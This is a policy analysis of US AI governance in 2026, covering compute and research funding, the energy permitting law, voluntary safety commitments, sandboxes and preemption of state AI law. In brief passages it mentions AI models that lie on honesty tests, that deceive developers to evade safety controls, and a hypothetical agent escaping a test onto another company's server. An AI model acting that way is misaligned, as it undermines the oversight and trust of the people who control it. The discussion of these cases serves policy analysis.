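The largest proposal by far is for the military. The fiscal 2027 defense request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about five times the NSF's 2026 budget, according to MeriTalk. Owning its computers would make the Pentagon less dependent on commercial data centers, though it would still need models from companies that may object to some uses, as Anthropic did.

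The administration wants to pay for this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that yearly appropriations should cover recurring needs. AI chips are a recurring need because they age quickly. If the equipment lasted five years, replacing it would cost about $9 billion a year, which a one-time bill would not cover. After January 3, the plan would also need support from the new Democratic majorities.

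The government already spends heavily on AI as a customer. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion and could spend up to $91.8 billion if they used the contracts in full. The Defense Department accounted for nearly 99 percent of the larger figure. These purchases may encourage companies to build military products, but they do little for university laboratories.

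### What public money adds

Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, nearly 50 times what the government spent on research mainly about AI. Another billion dollars of federal money would make little difference to how fast the leading companies improve chatbots, so the case for spending it depends on funding work that companies would not do.

Some of that work is research with no foreseeable product. In the 1980s Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of modern reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts, with support from the Air Force and the NSF. AI companies now rely on the method. One success doesn't prove that the average grant is worthwhile, but broader studies are also encouraging. The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens found that increases in federal nondefense research funding since the Second World War raised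 business productivity substantially, though only over many years. A grant made today might therefore produce results too late to affect a race that companies expect to settle within a few years.

Public money can also help small firms. The economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that had narrowly won an Energy Department grant with companies that had narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. Much larger second grants had little effect. Investors are far more eager to fund AI than they were to fund the energy startups Howell studied, so a general grant program for AI startups would probably achieve less.

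The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a think tank, argues for more spending partly on the grounds that China has raised public research funding and subsidized computing power. This is a better argument for funding research that private companies neglect than for matching China's subsidies, since American companies can already raise large sums themselves.

### Safety research as a public good

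Safety research is probably the strongest candidate for public money. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published method for detecting deception in models fits this definition because every developer can use it. It also makes people who never use AI safer.

Suppose such a method costs $40 million to develop, saves each of five companies $10 million, and spares the public $500 million in harm. No company would pay for it alone. If all five split the bill, each would pay $8 million and come out $2 million ahead, but each would do better still by letting the others pay. The method might therefore never be developed, even though its benefits would total $550 million.

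Companies pay for a good deal of safety research, partly because customers avoid unreliable products. Some of this research also makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped make chatbots commercially useful. Public money would therefore do the most good on research that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as showing that a leading company's safeguards fail or finding ways to make models with public weights harder to misuse.

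Congress has so far encouraged this work more than it has funded it. The Senate committee's report on the fiscal 2026 spending bill supported NSF research on the transparency and interpretability of AI, which might help people understand why a model acts as it does, but didn't specify an amount. Federal budget tables list AI research as a single category, so they don't show how much goes to safety. If Congress required the NSF to spend at least 10 percent of its AI budget on safety research, that would come to about $65 million a year, more than six times CAISI's budget.

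A grant program would achieve more if Congress also arranged secure access to the leading models for the researchers it funds. Academic researchers can examine models with public weights in detail, but those models are some months behind the best private ones.

### Power lines, permits and electricity bills

Data centers need a lot of electricity, and new power lines can take a decade or more to build. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is meant to shorten that construction time. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on November 9, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Support then shrank as Democrats objected to its environmental provisions, and the Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it on December 3.

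The law sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of lawsuit, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It also makes it harder for a new administration to revoke permits that an earlier one granted. This protects both wind farms and gas pipelines when the presidency changes hands, and it lets investors count on a permit lasting.

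The law will probably speed up AI less directly than its supporters suggest. Federal environmental reviews apply when a project needs federal land, money or permits. Many data centers sit on private land and mainly need state and local approval, so the law helps them mostly through the power lines and pipelines that serve them. It doesn't override county zoning rules or the more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers that voters passed in the midterms.

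The law responds to voters' anger over electricity bills by directing the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to change its pricing rules so that large data centers pay for the infrastructure they need. Suppose a utility builds a $600 million power line mainly for one data center that uses 5 percent of the region's electricity. If every customer paid according to use, the data center would pay $30 million and everyone else would pay $570 million.

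Heinrich, who helped write the bill, cited an estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under earlier policy. According to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs "BAAJA" bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026), he also cited an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that the law would cut electricity prices by 3 to 5 percent, saving households $50 to $78 a year by 2040. The extra $3.5 billion a year is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend on data centers, so it should not slow them much.

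Both estimates depend on rules that the commission has yet to write. Charging data centers for power lines also does not fully protect other customers, because the price of electricity itself rises for everyone if demand grows faster than supply. Requiring data centers to pay for new supply or build their own should help, but building their own could worsen air pollution for people nearby. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) describes on-site generation for data centers as a fast-growing and often highly polluting business.

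Environmental groups and many tribes opposed the law because it limits their chances to challenge projects. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, said it gives the administration two years to advance permits for drilling, mining and data centers on public land. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sought a vote on banning data centers there, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. The final law does not include that ban.

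Democrats who voted against the law wanted to wait and negotiate a better deal once their party takes control of both chambers in January. They can still seek changes through other bills. The No Harm Data Centers Act, from Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would make data centers pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require them to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and would give tax benefits only to those that meet efficiency standards. Warner's approach would cover data centers on private land that need no federal permit, because their owners still file federal tax returns.

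## Voluntary commitments, standards and sandboxes

Congress can also try to speed up AI development by imposing as few requirements on companies as possible. The government can ask companies for voluntary commitments, bring them together to write standards, and publish optional guidance. It can also exempt them from existing rules while they test new products. The Congressional Research Service found that many AI bills in the current Congress and the previous one relied on voluntary guidelines and companies' reports on their own tests rather than on bans or independent evaluations.

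The main attraction of voluntary commitments is speed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, and the EU took more than three years to adopt it. By July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the White House had safety commitments from seven companies. Those commitments did not need a vote in Congress, and they stayed in place when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

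### The NIST framework

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had requested in the 2020 AI law. Companies, trade associations and nonprofits helped write it. The framework divides risk management into four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage.

For example, a hospital might want software to warn nurses about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital would govern by giving someone the authority to turn the software off. It would map by working out whom the software affects and how it could fail. It would measure by checking how many cases the software misses and whether it misses more in some groups of patients. It would manage by deciding whether to use the software and how to monitor it.

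NIST does not inspect anyone or impose fines. Its framework also lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite decisions about software that misses one case in ten.

A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if customers write it into contracts. The hospital could refuse to buy from vendors that don't follow the framework, and the federal government could do the same on a much larger scale. NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework was voluntary when it came out in 2014, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Insurers can also charge less to companies that follow a standard, although some have begun to exclude claims related to generative AI from general business policies.

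Someone suing for negligence can point to a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following the usual practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. A federal appeals court held the owner responsible even though few tug companies supplied radios.

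Lawmakers can create a safe harbor, which legally protects companies that follow a standard. Ohio did this for data breaches in 2018. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defense to a company that finds its own violation and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

A safe harbor gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, but it can weaken their reason to do more. Suppose a vendor expects to pay $3 million in damages over a flawed product. If following the standard costs $1 million and removes that liability, the vendor will follow it, but will then have no financial reason to spend another $500,000 on a repair that prevents $2 million of harm. The NIST framework is a poor basis for complete immunity because it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A standard that set a limit on errors would be a better basis.

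Congress could also pay for better standards. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and three other senators, would authorize CAISI to write voluntary standards and develop benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The bill would also set up facilities where federal scientists could test AI systems.

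### What companies did about their 2023 promises

By July 2024, 16 companies had accepted eight White House commitments, including testing models, protecting weights and labeling AI-made images. The White House created no way to check whether they complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They answered these from material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

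The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 percent and Google 77 percent, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing nonpublic information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

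Much as a skeptic would predict, companies did well where keeping a promise helped sell the product, and badly where it cost money and customers couldn't see the result. The low security scores may be partly misleading, because the study counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three questions about model weights.

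Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labeling them. The study also could not show which promises companies would have kept without signing anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part. Congress could require such reports without requiring the commitments.

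### The Seoul pledge

Companies made a stronger promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the 20 eventual signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least part of the pledge. Late in the year, eight signatories still had no framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents on related subjects.

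Companies' existing safety frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

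Nuclear power is a harsh comparison for an industry as young as AI, and the study graded companies' documents rather than their behavior. Its most useful finding is probably that a company could score 54 percent, triple the median, by adopting the best practice its peers have already committed to on each criterion.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two cases in which one of these promises got in the way of a release and the company that made it decided what it meant. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding tool. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of hacking ability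 in its framework. Critics said the framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level, and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strictest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to its models' levels of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

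Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because finding a dangerous ability could force a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a promise to stop when tests find a dangerous ability can weaken those tests.

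The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviewers. Gallagher objects that Anthropic's stricter commitments had no legal force even before the company dropped them. To comply with California's law, Anthropic had published a separate, thinner document that defined levels of risk but did not bind the company to particular safeguards. In 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient.

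Anthropic's argument depends on an assumption that is hard to check. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, one fewer company would be building risky models. That would make things worse only if Anthropic's position among the leaders makes the others safer, or if its customers switched to more dangerous models. Both are possible, but a company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe them.

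### A promise between two companies

A small example shows when such promises survive. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each promised to hold back their next model until its safeguards work. If both wait, or both release early, they split a $12 billion market equally. If only one releases early, it takes $10 billion and leaves $2 billion. Every early release also costs each company $1 billion, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. Their profits, in billions of dollars, would be:

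| | Birch waits | Birch releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 6, Birch 6 | Alder 1, Birch 9 |
| **Alder releases early** | Alder 9, Birch 1 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder earns $3 billion more by breaking its promise, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore release early and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had waited. The table leaves out the harm to the public.

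The companies would keep the promise without enforcement if releasing first earned them less. If customers were slow to switch, for example, a company that released early alone might take $6.5 billion in sales and leave its rival $5.5 billion. Breaking the promise would then gain Alder $0.5 billion in sales and cost it $1 billion in damage, so both companies would wait. Something like this may have happened in September 2026, when OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). After a summer of incidents, another accident might have hurt OpenAI more than a delay would.

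Companies can also have reason to keep a promise if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose the companies face the original choice with each new model, and each waits as long as the other does. Once either breaks its promise, neither ever waits again. Breaking the promise gains Alder $3 billion once and costs it $2 billion in every later round. Waiting is worthwhile if Alder expects at least one and a half more rounds on average, which requires at least a 60 percent chance that the contest continues after each round. A company that thinks the next model will decide the race expects no later losses, so promises may fail when the stakes are highest.

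Disclosure helps because it lets others respond sooner. If Birch needed an extra round to discover that Alder had broken its promise, Alder would collect the $3 billion twice, and the required chance of another round would rise to about 77 percent. Disclosure can also turn customers against a company, but it has no effect unless someone reacts.

A large enough penalty works even if the companies meet only once. In this example, it would have to exceed $3 billion if regulators caught every violation, or $6 billion if they caught half of them. The FRONTIER Act's yearly maximum of $365 million per duty would be too small on its own.

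If the penalty were large enough, both companies would wait and earn $6 billion, more than they would earn without the law. A company can therefore sensibly drop a promise that binds only itself and ask for a law that binds its competitors too. Amodei's November requests for federal rules are consistent with this reasoning.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of its board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign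 "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding."

Like the voluntary testing program Trump ordered in June, the accord has no penalties. It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly, and repeated contact can help them keep their promises. But the audit reports go to each company's own board, so competitors and the public may not learn of a violation. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than companies grading only their own.

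Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups had urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. The accord may help their case, because companies that have agreed to outside audits will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impractical, and because the accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law.

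### How a sandbox works

Unlike voluntary commitments, which add duties, a regulatory sandbox temporarily waives or relaxes government rules so that a company can test a product. The company applies and names the rules that hinder the test. If the regulator grants the request, the waiver usually covers a limited period and a limited number of customers. The regulator monitors the test, and the company reports problems. When the waiver ends, the company must comply with the ordinary rules or stop.

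In January 2026, for example, Utah began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system worked alone. The state can learn from those checks how often the AI makes mistakes, which it could not have done if the old rule had kept the product off the market.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, opened the best-studied sandbox in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications for the first two groups. It reported that about 90 percent of the firms that completed testing in the first group went on toward a wider launch, and at least 40 percent attracted investment during or after their tests. The economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche later found that after entering, firms raised about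 15 percent more capital and were 50 percent more likely to raise any.

These results probably overstate the sandbox's effect because the regulator selected the firms. It wanted new products that were likely to benefit consumers and were ready to test, and firms with such products would probably have done better than the rejected ones anyway. The economists reduced this problem by using differences in when firms entered, but they could not remove it completely, since a firm may apply just as it is preparing to seek investors.

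The British results are also weak evidence for waiving rules. The sandbox relied heavily on limited licenses and advice, and the regulator could not waive acts of Parliament. The regulator's close attention may have reassured investors more than any exemption did. A rise in investment also does not show that customers were better off.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750) on September 10, 2025. The bill would let companies that develop or use AI apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of almost any federal agency rule.

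Suppose a lender wants to use an AI model that it can't fully explain, and applies for a waiver of the rule that lenders must explain why they refuse credit. The White House office would have 14 days to send the application to the agency that enforces the rule, which would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume that it did not object. The office would have to provide an agreement on limiting the risks within 45 days of approval, and the lender would have to sign it, so a waiver could begin about five months after the application.

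During the waiver, the lender would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours and tell customers that the product was a test. The waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The office would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the lender had broken the agreement and could not correct the problem. The program would end after 12 years.

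Under the bill, the office could not waive federal statutes or state laws, and consumers could still sue (Kraus 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). A waiver would free the lender from the details of the rule, but the lender would still have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires them.

Cruz argues that a sandbox "is not a free pass," according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. Kraus partly supports him, noting that many transportation rules assume a human driver and so fit self-driving vehicles badly. A company that wants such a rule changed may now wait years for the agency to rewrite it. But Kraus notes that the bill does nothing to encourage adapting old rules instead of removing them.

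The more serious problem is that if an agency refused a waiver because it thought people would get hurt, the White House office could overrule it within 60 days of an appeal. The office could also request waivers itself and decide the appeal when an agency refused. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls this an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." The bill also defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so it might not cover a family's loss of a house because a model wrongly refused them a mortgage.

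Each year the office would recommend that Congress repeal or amend rules that companies had operated safely without, and Congress could do so by simple majorities. This evidence would have the same weakness as the British results, since the office would be judging companies that had chosen to apply and that officials had approved. Rare harms would also be easy to miss. If a rule prevents one serious accident a year for every 1,000 companies, and 20 companies operated without it for two years, there would be a 96 percent chance of no accident, and the rule would look useless.

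The bill would do little for frontier developers now, because few federal rules apply to their models. It could matter much more if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, since the office could then waive the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for safety plans.

As of May 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2750* showed no action on the bill since its referral to Cruz's committee. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, and a new version would need their votes. The most obvious concession would be to bar the White House from overruling an agency that refuses to waive a rule it is responsible for.

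## Whether federal rules replace state rules

The SANDBOX Act would release companies only from federal rules, and most of the safety rules written for frontier developers are laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could override these state laws, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. A federal safety law could add to the protection people already have or reduce it, depending on how Congress writes the preemption clause.

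### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when a statute specifies which state laws it displaces. For example, the airline deregulation law of 1978 bars states from regulating fares, routes and services. Preemption is implied when a court infers it because a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or because federal rules cover the whole subject. States cannot set their own radiation standards for nuclear power plants, for instance, because courts have found that the federal government occupies that field.

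Federal law lets states set a minimum wage above the federal one, and many do, but it bars them from adding to the FDA's safety requirements for the riskiest medical devices.

A moratorium bars states from acting for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces theirs. It can last much longer than planned. In 1998 Congress barred new taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

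### The state laws at stake

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). The table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and two law firms' summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

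| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Large developers publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
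| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

California's law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI therefore would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack on that ground, though the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

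The FRONTIER Act would cover some companies that the states mostly leave alone. Midco, the hypothetical company with average revenue of $300 million a year, would have to publish a safety plan under the federal bill but not under any of the state laws. Conversely, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $500 million on AI in three years would count as large under California's law but not under the federal bill.

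California may soon go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations, which came out in November. Under these, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

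CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. California would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, which would remove a main weakness of the FRONTIER Act. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers could get before a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

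These are only recommendations. Newsom has drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor.

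### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress first came close to preempting state AI laws in 2025. The Republican budget bill included a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. A five-year compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters then failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, summed up the main objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing," according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

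President Trump next acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to a $42.5 billion broadband program's funding for purposes other than building networks. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors and lawmakers of both parties, many of whom questioned the order's legal basis.

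An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge. One of its grounds is that the Constitution limits how far states can burden interstate commerce. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that proposals in California and New York risk exceeding that limit because their costs fall largely outside those states. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the paper. The Supreme Court made the argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

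By late November 2026, no court had invalidated a state AI law because of the order or the task force's arguments. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the Commerce Department's list had stalled as of May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's objection seems strong, because Congress has not passed a statute on the subject and a policy statement lacks the force of law.

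Federal pressure has done more than court rulings to weaken or block state AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican bill on frontier safety was "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

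Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the order from taking effect. The act would protect states from losing federal money over their AI laws, but would not settle what happens to those laws when Congress writes its own safety rules.

### The preemption clauses of 2026

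In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. The proposal would have left states their general consumer protection and fraud laws, laws protecting children, zoning, and control over their own use of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a draft that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

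The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would set federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state ones. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but general laws and rules about models after deployment would still apply, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The federal transparency and auditing duties would also expire after three years, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

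The clause would have covered more than frontier safety. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The line between development and deployment would often have been hard to draw. A state could probably still require a chatbot to tell users it is not human, but if it required the company to train the model not to encourage self-harm, the company could argue that this was a rule about development. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze because they expected the industry to use it to challenge state measures in court.

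The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, replaced this with a list of subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bar on states placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so the ten states now suing OpenAI under consumer protection and similar laws could continue their suits. They would also keep rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases.

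The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the summary of that clause includes no three-year limit, so states would apparently give up less authority for longer.

The word "new" could also mean either obligations that states add after the act passes, which would leave the three existing laws in place, or obligations that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently did not intend the first meaning, because their summary lists the three laws as targets, but courts give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' explanations.

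The list also leaves out emergency shutdowns and limits on using AI to build its successors, two of California's main proposals. A developer could argue that the bill impliedly preempts these proposals because it gives emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. California could reply that the bill makes those powers exclusive only among federal officials, which suggests that Congress knew how to exclude the states and chose not to.

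Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. The industry would gain less from a minimum, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The terms of that bargain depend on the rest of the bill.

### One incident under each version

Suppose California has enacted its 48-hour deadline and applied it to any loss of control. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, Bigco, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and entered another company's server. Nobody is hurt. The table shows what Bigco would have to do about that California rule and any federal one:

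| Version | What Bigco must do |
|---|---|
| No federal law | Report to California by Wednesday at 9 a.m. |
| 2025 moratorium | Nothing, for up to ten years |
| December 2025 order | Report to California by Wednesday; the state may lose broadband money |
| June 2026 draft | Report to CAISI within 15 days; California could not enforce its deadline for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Report to the Commerce Department by Thursday at 9 a.m. |
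| Trahan's November floor | Report to California by Wednesday and to the Commerce Department, probably by Thursday |

Under the July bill, California's attorney general could still sign up to receive the federal report, so the state would get the same information, but a day later and without the power to set its own deadline. California would have lost much more under the June draft. However, if the agent had been working for a customer instead of in a test, the state could have argued that its rule concerned a deployed system and still applied.

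A federal floor works easily for deadlines, because a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both. It is harder to apply to auditors. Suppose California assigned Bigco an auditor while federal law let Bigco choose its own. Bigco could obey both laws by paying for two assessments, so ordinary conflict preemption might not free it from California's rule. The two auditors might recommend different corrections.

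Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only for incidents that injure people, while the federal law requires them within 72 hours for every incident. One model is the federal medical privacy rules, which compare state and federal law one provision at a time and keep the stricter provision. Under that method, Bigco would report injuries within 48 hours and everything else within 72.

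### What differing laws cost

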